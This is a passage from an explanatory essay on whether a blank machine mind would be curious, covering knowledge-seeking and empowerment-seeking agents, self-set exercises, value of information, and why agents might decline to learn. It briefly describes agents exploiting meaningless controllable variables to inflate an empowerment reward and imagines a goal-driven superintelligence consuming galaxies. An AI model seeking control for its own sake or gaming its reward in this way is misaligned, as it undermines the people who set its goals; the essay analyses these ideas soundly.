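Aslanides and colleagues tested small approximations of these agents in a 10 × 10 maze. One tile was a dispenser that dispensed a reward at random, 75% of the time. When the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was, finding it left them nothing more to learn. The entropy-seeking agents then stayed beside it, because its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. The information-seeking agent now valued every action equally, so it wandered at random.

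When the agents started unsure what any tile contained, the information-seeking agent found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had covered over 90% of the maze by step 440. In another demonstration, from the accompanying thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), a tile next to the starting point produced random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stayed there, while the information-seeking agent kept exploring.

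Entropy-seeking can fail in a stranger way, by favoring an action that teaches the agent nothing about which world it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two equally likely worlds and two buttons. Button A ends the world nine times in ten, and otherwise shows a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other. Button B shows a 0 half the time and otherwise ends the world, whichever world the agent is in. The agent can therefore learn which world it is in only by pressing A. But if the entropy formula leaves out the probability that the world ends, it gives A a value of about 0.43 bits and B a value of 0.5, so the agent prefers B. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one fixes this by raising A's value to one bit and lowering B's to zero.

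*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking agent and proved that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. The paper also showed that the agent avoids inescapable traps. It doesn't need a built-in fear of them, because an agent that gets stuck can't learn much more.

Information gain deals with the television, but whether it deals with the saw marks depends on the agent's prior. If every pattern of marks counts as a different possible world, each board carries hundreds of bits and the agent has good reason to study the whole wall. If "the marks fall at random" counts as a single world, it learns almost nothing from the same boards. The vocabulary's 2,000 bits likewise depend on treating every way of matching words to pictures as a separate world. Two information-seeking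 machines with different priors could therefore use the same formula in the same library and choose to study different things. McCarthy wanted his robot child to care more about lunch than about the wall, and the formula doesn't contain that preference.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different kind of drive in 2005. Empowerment is how much influence an agent's available actions have over its future, measured in bits. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, give the original definition as

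$$\text{Empowerment}(s_t)=\max_{\omega}\,I\left(A_{t:t+K-1};S_{t+K}\mid s_t\right)$$

Suppose the agent takes *K* actions from state *s*, and an observer who sees only the result tries to infer the actions. *I* is the number of bits the observer learns about the actions from the result, and ω is the mix of actions that maximizes this number. In a predictable world, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. Magrans de Abril and Kanai describe empowerment as the reverse of curiosity, because information flows from the agent into the world.

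At the abacus the machine can choose among 1,024 results, so its empowerment there is 10 bits. It has 2 bits at the vocabulary desk and 1 at the tide desk. The lottery has 64 possible results, but the machine can't influence which one comes up, so it has zero bits there. A machine that seeks empowerment therefore spends all week at the abacus, the one subject it has already mastered, and learns nothing.

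With a longer horizon, the machine might study the language after all. It could learn the whole vocabulary in 20 weeks. If it could then ask the librarian for any of 4,096 books, that would be worth 12 bits, more than the abacus offers. The machine would then learn the language only to gain more control, not out of curiosity.

People might call any of these machines curious, but the word doesn't tell you which of the four desks to look at.

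An empowerment-seeking agent's interests also depend on its body. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put simulated agents in a small world of movable blocks. One kind could climb, another could fly, and a third could do neither. With empowerment as their only motive, they all rearranged the blocks. The flying agents cleared the middle of the world, where they had the most room to manoeuvre, and often left the corners alone. After 1,000 turns, a world built by a flying or climbing agent generally gave that kind of agent more empowerment than it gave the other kinds. Blank machines with the same drive but different bodies, such as one with wheels and one with hands, could therefore change the same room in different ways.

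### Agents that built shelters

Until recently, empowerment took too much computation to calculate in anything much larger than a toy world. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) reports a method that works in larger worlds. The method trains one network to carry out many behaviours, or skills, each with its own code. A second network predicts from the results which skill the agent was using. If its predictions are reliable, the skills have clearly different effects, and the agent has a lot of control from where it started. The agent then gets a reward for going to places where its skills score well.

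The hardest test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The player collects materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights zombies, and the game tracks 22 achievements. Each agent spent 100 steps looking for an empowered position and then up to 900 steps using one of its skills. The agents received no reward for achievements.

After about a billion steps of practice, the agents unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per game. Ji and colleagues report that the previous best agents that explore through intrinsic motivation unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agents gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. They killed or dodged enemies, presumably because a dead agent has no influence. Early in training, when enemies came at night, some agents used plants and crafting tables to build what Ji and colleagues call houses.

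Nobody told the agents to make a sword or a shelter, but Ji and colleagues did influence their interests by deciding what empowerment would cover. In Crafter they restricted it to the agent's inventory, a list of 12 quantities such as wood and tools. This was sensible because an agent seeking control over its own health might learn to damage it. Still, an agent rewarded for controlling its inventory will take an interest in the items that go into it. Twelve of the game's 22 achievements consist of acquiring one of those items, so the score partly measures what the researchers had asked for.

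Another of their experiments shows the effect of this choice. A simulated four-legged "ant" shared an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables, including the ant's joints and position, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When the researchers kept the same formula and arena but had empowerment cover only the ball's two coordinates, the ant went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions.

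Some such list may be unavoidable. Ji and colleagues warn that an agent with no restrictions can score highly by changing things that are controllable but meaningless. A joint can take infinitely many angles, so in principle an agent could gain unlimited empowerment by making tiny movements. In the ant experiments, they blurred the observations slightly to make tiny differences worthless. Achievements and empowerment also don't always go together. One variant of the method unlocked more than nine achievements, but its reward was no longer a proper estimate of empowerment.

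The shelters are harder to explain with the list, because a shelter isn't an inventory item. The agents may well build them, as it appears, to survive the night and keep their options open. The shelters could also be partly a by-product of inventory control, since placing plants and crafting tables uses up saplings and wood, and an agent practising control over its stock of both would leave plants and tables around. A run without enemies would help to separate these explanations. The evidence for the shelters comes from selected episodes, at least one from each of five training runs, so it doesn't establish how often the agents built them.

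Agents that aren't seeking empowerment build shelters too. The expert agent in *CrafterDojo* (2025), which learned to unlock the game's achievements and was penalized for dying, built shelters on water when it needed to sleep. Walls protect against zombies, so they are useful to almost any agent that has to survive the night.

### Systems that set their own exercises

A machine could also learn by setting its own problems. The best-known recent example is Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025. One language model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. It might have to work out what a short program outputs for a given input, or find an input that would produce a given output. A computer runs the program to check the answer, so no person has to write the puzzles or mark the answers.

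The part of the model that sets the puzzles gets a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeds. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is one minus the success rate, which favours puzzles the model can only just solve. This is similar to rewarding learning progress, although it measures difficulty rather than improvement.

It also has a version of the lottery problem. A puzzle that the solver gets right by luck one time in 64 would earn a reward of about 0.98, given enough attempts to measure the rate accurately. The designers avoid this with a hand-written rule that runs each program more than once and rejects it if the outputs differ.

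R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published later in 2025, uses two copies of a model. The first sets mathematics problems and gets the most reward when the second answers them correctly half the time. No separate program checks the answers, so the system treats the second copy's most common answer as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. A machine that set and marked its own work in this way could become steadily more confident in its mistakes.

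Both systems train without human-written problems, and Absolute Zero's full title includes the words "zero data", but each starts from a language model already trained on human text. When the model invents a puzzle about sorting a list, it draws on what programmers have found worth sorting. Its builders have also decided that the subject will be programming or mathematics, so the model chooses only the exercises within that subject.

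The agents in Crafter come closer to the thought experiment in this respect. They practised skills that no person had named, and they had no language model from which to learn what people usually do with wood.

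## Would a mind with other goals need to be curious?

The agents in Crafter gathered wood because their reward measured how much they could control. Most goals an engineer might give a machine have nothing to do with control or knowledge. Suppose a machine's goal is to get as much electricity as possible, and it places no value on understanding the world. In the library with the four desks, it might still have a good reason to sit down at one of them and learn.

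### The value of information

A solar panel and a tide mill stand outside the library, and the machine can use one of them each day. The panel always gives 10 units of electricity. The mill gives 30 units if high water comes at a suitable time, and otherwise nothing. Two of the eight possible times suit the mill, so as far as the machine knows, the mill has a 25% chance of working today. The mill would give 7.5 units on average, so the machine uses the panel.

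Now suppose that before it chooses, the machine can find out when high water will come. One time in four, it will learn that the mill is going to work, and get 30 units. The other three times, it will use the panel and get 10. Its average rises from 10 to 15, so it should be willing to give up anything less than 5 units for the information.

Decision theorists call this difference the value of information:

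$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big(U(a)\mid I\big)\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}\big(U(a)\big)$$

*U* is utility, or how much the agent values a result, *a* is an action, and *I* is what the agent might learn. The first term is the utility the agent expects if it learns *I* before choosing an action, and the second is the utility it expects if it chooses now.

The value of information is zero at the other three desks, because nothing the machine could learn there would change its choice from the panel to the mill. That includes the 2,000 bits of vocabulary that the information-seeking machine preferred. If the library's only tide table were in the foreign language, the vocabulary would also have value, but only for reading the table.

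Even information about the right question can be worth nothing. Suppose a fisherman forecasts whether the mill will work, and he is right 80% of the time. A favourable forecast raises the chance to 57%, so the machine goes to the mill. After an unfavourable one, it stays at the panel. The machine then averages 12.5 units, so the forecast is worth 2.5. If he is right only 60% of the time, a favourable forecast raises the chance to one in three. The mill then averages 10 units, the same as the panel, so the machine gains nothing from the forecast. An information-seeking machine would still want it a little, because it shifts the probabilities.

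### Good's theorem

In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a paper Hosiasson published in 1931 as another forerunner.

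The proof takes a few lines. Call the agent's best action at present *a*\*. Whatever result *k* it finds, it can still take *a*\*, so its best option after learning is at least as good as *a*\*. Averaging over the possible results gives

$$\sum_k P(k)\max_a \mathbb{E}\big(U(a)\mid k\big)\;\ge\;\sum_k P(k)\,\mathbb{E}\big(U(a^*)\mid k\big)=\mathbb{E}\big(U(a^*)\big)=\max_a\mathbb{E}\big(U(a)\big)$$

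The left side is what the agent expects if it learns first, and the right side is what it expects if it doesn't. The two are equal only if *a*\* would remain a best choice after every result the agent thinks possible. Otherwise learning first is strictly better.

The theorem is about averages. A machine that follows the better fisherman will sometimes act on a wrong forecast and catch nothing, and on those days it would have done better not to ask for a forecast.

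The proof also needs several assumptions. Getting the information must take no time or money, and it must not change the world or remove an option. Choosing an action must not change the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states of the world. As Skyrms points out, the agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) add that the prior must be a proper probability distribution, even over infinitely many possibilities. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, and the cases where it fails matter for a mind deciding whether to refuse information.

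The agent doesn't have to know what form its evidence will take. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even if the agent is only going to think, as long as it trusts the process. Trusting the process means, for example, that if the agent supposes it will be 70% sure of something after thinking, then on that supposition it should be 70% sure now. A machine that trusted its reasoning in this way could therefore expect to gain from thinking about the tides without turning over another card.

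London and Mohseni extend the idea from facts to values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Each sees dividing it as a loss until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The gain comes from having more options to choose among. Suppose an agent values "divide the orange" at 5, then notices two equally likely ways of dividing it, worth 8 and 2. The average is still 5, but the agent can now choose the one worth 8. An agent with goals therefore has a reason to study them. The indifferent machine doesn't gain this reason, because it values every way of dividing the orange equally.

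### Exploring and exploiting

Studying usually means giving something up. If the machine has to spend a week at the tide desk, it loses 70 units from the panel. Afterwards it gains 5 units a day, so it needs another 14 days to make up the loss. Studying the tides is therefore worthwhile only if the machine has more than 21 days left to run, and a machine with a year left should start immediately.

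Researchers call this the trade-off between exploring (trying options to find out how good they are) and exploiting (using the best option found so far). The standard example is a row of levers, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. An agent that never explores may keep pulling a poor lever, but if it never stops exploring, it wastes what it has learned.

An agent can learn to make this trade-off without any reward for exploring. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained one to choose among three levers whose payout probabilities stayed the same for an average of 30 rounds before changing. Its only reward was the payout. It scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is knowing the best lever from the start. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each lever with a probability equal to its estimated chance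 of being the best, scored 0.61.

The agent explored only when it could use the results. When the levers changed after one round on average, its score fell to 0.04, which is no better than chance given the margin of error. The same thing happened when Rentschler and Roberts cut its memory to the last 32 items in its record of actions and rewards. In a second task, where the agent had to cross a grid without falling into holes, it scored 0.67, but its score fell to about zero when the grid kept changing or its memory was too short.

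Rentschler and Roberts also trained an agent to care only about its reward in the current round, so it gained nothing by learning things for later rounds. On the grid, its score dropped from 0.67 to 0.41, but with the levers it did about as well as before. There, it still varied its choices at first and settled down as evidence came in, which they attribute to an accidental imitation of Thompson sampling. An agent can therefore appear to investigate without loving knowledge or planning to use it.

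However, the agent learned what exploring leads to from records of random actions, so it didn't have to choose to explore. It also didn't start as a blank mind, since it was a modified version of Llama 3.2, a language model already trained on human text.

### The behaviour, the drive and the end

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separates three things that people often call curiosity. The first is a behaviour, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until you can explain it. The second is the drive that evolution gave us, which makes us behave that way. The third is curiosity as something we value for its own sake and would be sorry to lose.

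Soares accepts that a capable AI will probably need to behave curiously, but it doesn't follow that the AI will have the human drive or value finding things out as an end. He compares this to survival. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has to avoid being hit by a truck, but it can work that out from its goal, without fearing death.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argue the point at greater length in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a mind could do without curiosity by estimating the value of information and investigating whatever scores well. This is their reply to people who expect a superintelligence to share human feelings because those feelings are useful.

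Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could investigate odd things without feeling curious, even though the value of some discoveries seems impossible to estimate in advance. A person who digs at an odd patch of dirt on a whim and finds treasure was not acting entirely without reason, because human instincts already rank things to investigate. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious, a discoloured patch of ground slightly curious, and the fact that their hands are still attached to their wrists not curious at all. A mind without the feeling could notice that squawks and odd patches have sometimes led to something valuable, and adopt a policy of always checking squawks and digging when it takes little effort.

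They also think human curiosity is badly tuned. People once found Thor's anger a satisfying explanation of lightning, while students who learn how lightning works are often bored by the mathematics, though it is far more useful. A mind that calculated which subjects were useful could study them without having to enjoy them.

A mind with other goals might see no reason to give itself the enjoyment that humans get from curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors. You open car doors to get into cars, and the drug wouldn't help you with your shopping. It might even keep you in the car park, opening and closing the door. Likewise, a chess player who became fond of her pawns would probably play worse than one who protected them only when that helped her win.

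The difference between calculating and being curious should show when there is nothing useful left to learn. Suppose an AI wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe for a million years, and during that time it would look like an extremely adventurous cook. It might then turn the remaining galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake, which it would eat forever without getting bored.

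Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument less firmly than its title suggests. They think that in a superintelligence, calculation would most likely serve the purpose that curiosity serves in humans, but they don't think it is the only possibility. They allow that useful habits of investigation might become part of what an AI values, as happened in humans. They are more confident that an AI won't care about the specifically human kind of curiosity.

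The cheesecake eater shows that a mind could investigate very thoroughly without valuing knowledge as an end. Whether calculation is the most likely outcome is a separate question. The answer depends partly on whether a finished mind would rewrite its own goals, replacing its drives with something more efficient, and partly on whether it could have become so capable by calculating in the first place.

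### Can a beginner estimate what it doesn't know?

To work out what the tide table was worth, the machine had to know that the mill existed, what it could produce, which tides suited it, and how likely those tides were. A machine on its first day knows none of this, not even that tides exist, so it can't calculate the value of studying them.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) make the requirement exact in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*. To value an answer before seeing it, an agent averages over the answers it might get. If it doesn't know which question the information will settle, it also needs a prior, meaning probabilities for the kinds of thing it might learn.

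The reply about the patch of dirt doesn't fully answer this, because the mind in that reply studies a record of earlier cases in which curiosity was useful, and the thought experiment provides no such record. Suppose digging uses 1 unit of electricity, and one odd patch in 200 hides a battery holding 300 units. Digging then yields 1.5 units on average, which is more than it uses. But if the machine starts out certain that only one patch in 1,000 hides a battery, it expects 0.3 units from each hole, so it never digs and never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

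A machine that was unsure about the rate would do better. It would consider how much it could learn from the first few holes about every later patch, and if it expected to pass thousands of patches, a few dozen trial holes might be worth digging. So the calculation can lead a beginner to explore, provided that its prior allows for results better than it expects.

AIXI can put a value on any investigation from the first step, because the worlds it considers already include some with tides and some with buried batteries. Even so, Leike proved that some priors stop it from exploring. A mind without a curiosity drive will investigate only if its prior makes investigating seem useful enough for its other goals. An engineer who wanted the machine to dig could get much the same result by adding a small reward for digging or by giving it a prior with a higher probability of finding something useful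 underground.

By Good's theorem, a machine that trusts its own learning won't lower its expected utility by looking at an unknown subject, provided the look uses no time or other resources. But this machine has only a week and four desks to choose from, so it also needs to know which look is worth most, and the theorem doesn't settle that.

### Getting there

One commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but asks "how do you get there?" In the commenter's view, a drive to investigate gives a learner something to improve at while its real goal is still out of reach. An infant can't work out that banging spoons will later help it use tools, but if it bangs them anyway, it will know more by the time it starts using tools.

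The best experimental support for this reply comes from Norman and Clune's *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023). They found that agents trained to maximise their total reward over many rounds can learn not to explore, even when they need to explore to get a high total. Early in training, an agent uses its discoveries so unreliably that exploring lowers its reward, so it learns to stop exploring.

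To see the trap in the tide mill example, suppose a beginner checks the tide every morning but then chooses the right power source only half the time. It averages 8.75 units a day, but would get 10 if it ignored the tide and always used the panel. Checking gives it more power than that only if it chooses correctly more than 60% of the time, and it can't practise using the answer once it has stopped checking. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this machine, because the proof assumes that the agent will correctly use what it learns.

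In one test, Norman and Clune gave the agents a row of levers. The first lever always gave more points than the average lever but fewer than the best. A standard method called RL² averaged 56 points, while Thompson sampling averaged 123. RL² mostly pulled the first lever, and longer training didn't help. In two harder tasks, a maze and a search for treasure in the dark, three standard methods all scored close to zero.

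Norman and Clune's own method trains two behaviors, one that exploits and one that explores. The exploring behavior is rewarded when the exploiting one then does better than it had before. They combine the two only after training, so poor exploitation never discourages exploration. The method collected 128 points on the levers and did several times better than the standard methods in the treasure hunt and the maze.

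This seems to conflict with the success of Rentschler and Roberts's greedy agent, but the training probably explains the difference. Their agent learned from random actions, so it kept seeing the results of every lever, even those it would not have chosen itself. Norman and Clune's standard agents had to learn from their own choices. A blank machine alone in the world would too, unless its builders made it act at random some of the time.

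Norman and Clune's results therefore support a separate incentive to explore during learning, but not valuing knowledge as an end, because the explorer gets credit only for discoveries that help the exploiter. In Soares's terms, the explorer has the behaviour and perhaps something like a drive.

Evolution may have solved the same problem with a drive. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar attempt in software, in which Alet and colleagues had one program search for curiosity bonuses while another learned by ordinary reinforcement learning with each bonus added to its reward. The search found bonuses that worked across very different tasks. This is evidence that a drive can be a good way to learn, but the search only looked for bonuses, so the result doesn't show whether something else would have worked as well.

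The writer Gwern Branwen suggests alternatives to curiosity in a reply to Soares. He thinks curiosity appears only where an agent's circumstances make it useful, and that machines' circumstances can be very different from ours. For example, thousands of robots could share everything they learn. Each might occasionally act at random, or commit itself to one theory of the world as completely as a fanatic and succeed or fail by it, while the shared model learned from all of them. The group would explore very well even though none of the robots was curious.

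Gwern's example of the robots counters the claim that every capable mind must pass through a curious stage. The example applies less well to a single machine that has nobody to share its findings with and can't risk being destroyed to test a theory. For that machine, a built-in push to investigate looks like the simplest way to start, though the push could be a drive, some random behaviour or a generous prior. If it were a drive, the machine's builders could remove it later, once the machine could see for itself why investigating is useful.

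### The cost of calculating

Even an experienced mind would have trouble calculating the best set of subjects to learn. With 20 subjects to choose from, there are about a million possible reading lists. The machine can't value each subject separately and add up the results, because some are valuable only together, such as a foreign tide table and the vocabulary needed to read it.

Calculating also takes time, so the machine has to decide whether a calculation is worth doing, which is another question about the value of information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe this regress for an agent that buys facts, then facts about which facts to buy, and so on. In general the regress never ends, so they have the agent stop at a fixed depth.

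They also give an example where treating the levels separately goes wrong. You can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. Boiled legumes are best, rice is unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. The facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy bear directly on the choice of meal. The fact that boiling removes the toxins helps you decide which of those two facts is worth having. If you use the fact about boiling only for that decision and no longer have it when you choose the meal, you end up eating rice.

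A real mind would need shortcuts. "Look into anything that surprises you" is a good one, because it takes almost no computation to apply and stops the regress. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since their calculating mind also follows policies such as always checking squawks. But a policy that the mind follows automatically, without working out the value of each case, starts to resemble what Soares calls a drive. Because calculating takes effort, there is good reason to expect any finite mind to use some rule of thumb, but only fairly weak reason to expect it to value following that rule.

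### Does an ideal agent seek empowerment anyway?

So far we have treated curiosity and empowerment as drives an engineer might add to an agent or leave out. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that a drive for empowerment, or influence over one's own future, is already part of the mathematics of the ideal agent. If they are right, an ideal agent that sought electricity would also seek control, and not only because control helps it get electricity.

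They start from Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Instead of searching through every possible plan, Self-AIXI learns to predict its own future behaviour, and picks the action that looks best given that prediction. Hayashi and Takahashi score each action *a* as

$$Q(a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\zeta(a)}$$

*Q* is the reward the agent expects, ζ is its prediction of its own behaviour, π\* is the best possible behaviour, and λ is the weight on the second term. They then relate the gap between ζ and π\* to a quantity called variational empowerment, an estimate of empowerment that a learning agent can work with. Simplified to one step, the relation is

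$$\text{estimate}=I-D(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)$$

*I* is the information that passes from the agent's actions to their results, and *D* is the gap. As the agent learns, its behaviour approaches the best possible, the gap shrinks to zero, and the estimate rises. From this they conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow if "maximises" has its ordinary meaning. Closing the gap raises the estimate to *I* but doesn't make *I* larger. Similarly, repairing a gauge that reads too low raises the reading but not the pressure in the tank. By contrast, an agent that seeks empowerment, such as the machine that stayed at the abacus, goes where *I* itself is large.

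Another difficulty with *I* is that Hayashi and Takahashi base it on the best possible behaviour, whereas empowerment depends on the mix of actions whose results would tell an observer most about which action was taken. If the best behaviour is always to pull the left lever, an observer who knows this learns nothing about the action from the result, so the information is zero however many levers there are.

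The two goals can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the machine must choose a room to stay in forever. One room has an abacus with 1,024 settings and supplies 9 units of electricity a day. The other has nothing to adjust and supplies 10. A machine that knew this and wanted electricity would choose the second room, where its empowerment is zero. So would AIXI, if electricity were its reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that their agent eventually performs as well as AIXI, which would mean it can't keep choosing the abacus.

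The extra term is also an addition to Self-AIXI, and setting λ to zero restores the original agent. In an appendix, Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that the term can drop out when the best behaviour always favours a single action. They describe λ as positive in one passage and negative in another, although its sign determines whether the term pushes the agent away from the best behaviour or towards it. The formula also depends on the best behaviour, which is what the agent is trying to discover. The paper has no experiments that might show how such an agent would act.

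Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate the drive with two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which leaves the agent more options. They suggest that an agent interested only in outside reward might be indifferent between the two, while an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the region with more options. But AIXI adds up reward over its whole life, so it would also prefer that region if the extra options were likely to lead to more reward later. Its reason would be instrumental, which is the kind of reason they wanted to go beyond.

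They argue more convincingly that any agent simple enough to run needs an explicit way of exploring because, unlike AIXI, it can't consider every possible future. Norman and Clune's agents, which got stuck on the first lever, are a practical example. This gives engineers a reason to add a drive to explore, but it doesn't show that the ideal agent already had one.

### When is a term in an equation something the agent wants?

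You can rearrange the equations of almost any planning agent to include a curiosity bonus. The machine that checks the tide expects 15 units of electricity. You could write this as 10 + 5, where 10 is what it would expect without learning and 5 is the value of information. Writing it this way doesn't change the machine, whose only goal is still electricity, although it behaves as if the 5 were a reward for finding things out. If a storm destroys the mill, the 5 becomes zero and the machine stops reading about tides.

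A second machine's builders really have added a bonus, worth one unit of electricity for every ten bits it learns. A week at the vocabulary desk gives it 2,000 bits, which count as 200 units, while a week at the panel gives it 70 units. Because of the bonus, it goes to the vocabulary desk and gives up electricity it also wants.

That is a better test than looking for a term in the equations, but it needs care, because a student who gives up a salary to study law may be doing it for a larger salary later. We can tell the two motives apart only when the knowledge can't be useful later, such as on the last day before the machine shuts down for good. The first machine would spend that day at the solar panel, while the second would go on learning words it would never use.

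Even if its builders deliberately reward a machine for learning, it may not end up wanting to learn for its own sake, since rewards and final goals can differ. Curiosity can also begin as a means and become an end. Evolution presumably favoured it because knowledge was useful, but people now enjoy learning about distant galaxies that will never be of any use to them. Similarly, a machine that at first checked the tide only to generate electricity from a tide mill might come to want the knowledge for its own sake. You couldn't tell from its original equations, so you would have to take away the mill and see whether it still checked the tide.

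## Why might such a mind decline to learn?

Suppose the machine is free to study in a library but spends every day for a year in a bare side room, next to a power socket. Several quite different mechanisms would produce this behaviour, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that the machine is lazy, frightened, contented or defiant. Under most of these mechanisms, the machine is acting rationally given its beliefs and goals.

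### When learning costs too much

The simplest explanation is that studying isn't worth the time or energy it takes. Good's theorem covers only free information. Field and Bonsall (2018) showed in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* that if collecting information lowers an animal's fitness by *c* and can't lead the animal to do anything better, the information's value is −*c*, so the animal is fitter without it. This happens when only one action would keep the animal alive, when it will see the same thing whatever it does, or when it can notice a danger but can't respond.

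Field and Bonsall prove that ignorance can be advantageous, and they suggest that this may help explain sleep. Biologists usually assume that sleep serves some vital function and that animals have to become unresponsive for it to work. Field and Bonsall think the unresponsiveness might have come first, in animals that gained nothing by staying alert. They have no experiment on sleep to support this idea.

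Thinking also takes time and effort. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives an example in which someone shows you a number and asks whether it is prime. You win $1,000 if you answer correctly, lose $1,000 if you answer wrongly, and get $1 if you pass. Most people would pass unless the number was easy, even though they have all the information they need. In another version, you get 10 points for a correct answer and 1 for passing, but lose 10 if you calculate for too long. If the only method you know is too slow, a correct answer leaves you with zero points, so you should pass.

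The same reasoning can lead an agent to stop reading evidence. Suppose the machine earns one unit for correctly guessing whether a distant lamp is on. It can read reports about the lamp, each of which is right 80% of the time, but it loses 0.02 units for each one it reads. If it goes with the majority, it will be right 80% of the time with one report, about 90% with three, 94% with five and 97% with seven. Reading five reports instead of three gains it slightly more than the 0.04 units it loses, but reading seven instead of five gains it less. A machine that had to decide in advance how many reports to read would choose five.

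Halpern and Pass point out that this can make a disagreement permanent. Suppose two machines read reports on whether the lamp is on or off, and each stops when one answer is ahead by three. One starts with a lean towards "off" worth one report, and the other with an equal lean towards "on". The first two reports are "off" and the next four are "on". The machine that leaned towards "off" stops after two reports, convinced that the lamp is off. The other reads all six and becomes convinced that it is on.

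Similar reasoning can explain why people often keep what they have. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors, who already had a plan, chose the new ones much less often than newly hired professors did. Someone who is fairly happy with her plan can reasonably decide not to spend time comparing it with others. A machine that already has a reliable power supply may have just as good a reason not to learn more.

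But a machine can also decline to learn something useful because it measures the benefit badly. Halpern and Pass imagine a valuable secret in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 cuts the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. The ordinary value-of-information formula still seems to give those digits no value, because they don't change the probability of any possible secret. Halpern and Pass extend the formula to count the computation that information saves.

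### A belief that never gets tested

The machine may instead stay in the side room because it thinks leaving would be a disaster. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how to give AIXI a similar belief that it might never test.

They start with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "stay in the side room". They then describe a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. They choose a prior that puts most of its weight on this world and spreads the rest over all the other computable worlds. They call it the dogmatic prior, because the threat of punishment keeps the agent following an arbitrary rule.

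Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per step. The machine gets 0.5 per step in the side room, and it is 99% sure that leaving would mean zero forever. Even if it would get the highest possible reward in the remaining cases, leaving is worth only

$$0.99\times 0+0.01\times 1=0.01$$

per step. Staying is worth fifty times as much, so the machine stays.

Experience doesn't correct the belief, because the punishing world and the normal ones look exactly the same from inside the room. Every quiet day is equally likely in both, so after a million of them the machine is still 99% sure. It hasn't ruled out any computable world, it has updated its probabilities correctly every time, and staying is the right choice given its beliefs.

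Leike and Hutter's theorem guarantees this behaviour only while the agent expects more than a minimum reward from following the rule, about 0.01 per step in this example. Suppose the socket starts to fail and staying yields only 0.005 per step. If the machine expects 0.8 per step outside when leaving is safe, its expected reward from leaving is 0.008 per step after accounting for the risk, so it will leave.

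The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of a common problem, though nobody would choose it on purpose. Leike and Hutter note that no universal prior makes AIXI explore enough, so it can keep its initial bias indefinitely. Simpler learners can get stuck through bad luck, like Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, under which an agent with a limited lifespan believes that its actions don't matter. It is as if the machine's controls might be rewired at random before every action. The machine can't use what a button does today to predict what it will do tomorrow, so doing nothing is as good as any other plan.

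Another agent might do nothing because it demands too much proof. Hutter designed a computable relative of AIXI that follows a program only if it can prove that the program doesn't exaggerate its expected reward. Leike constructed a case in which any such proof would also show that the agent's own system of arithmetic is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent never approves a program and never acts.

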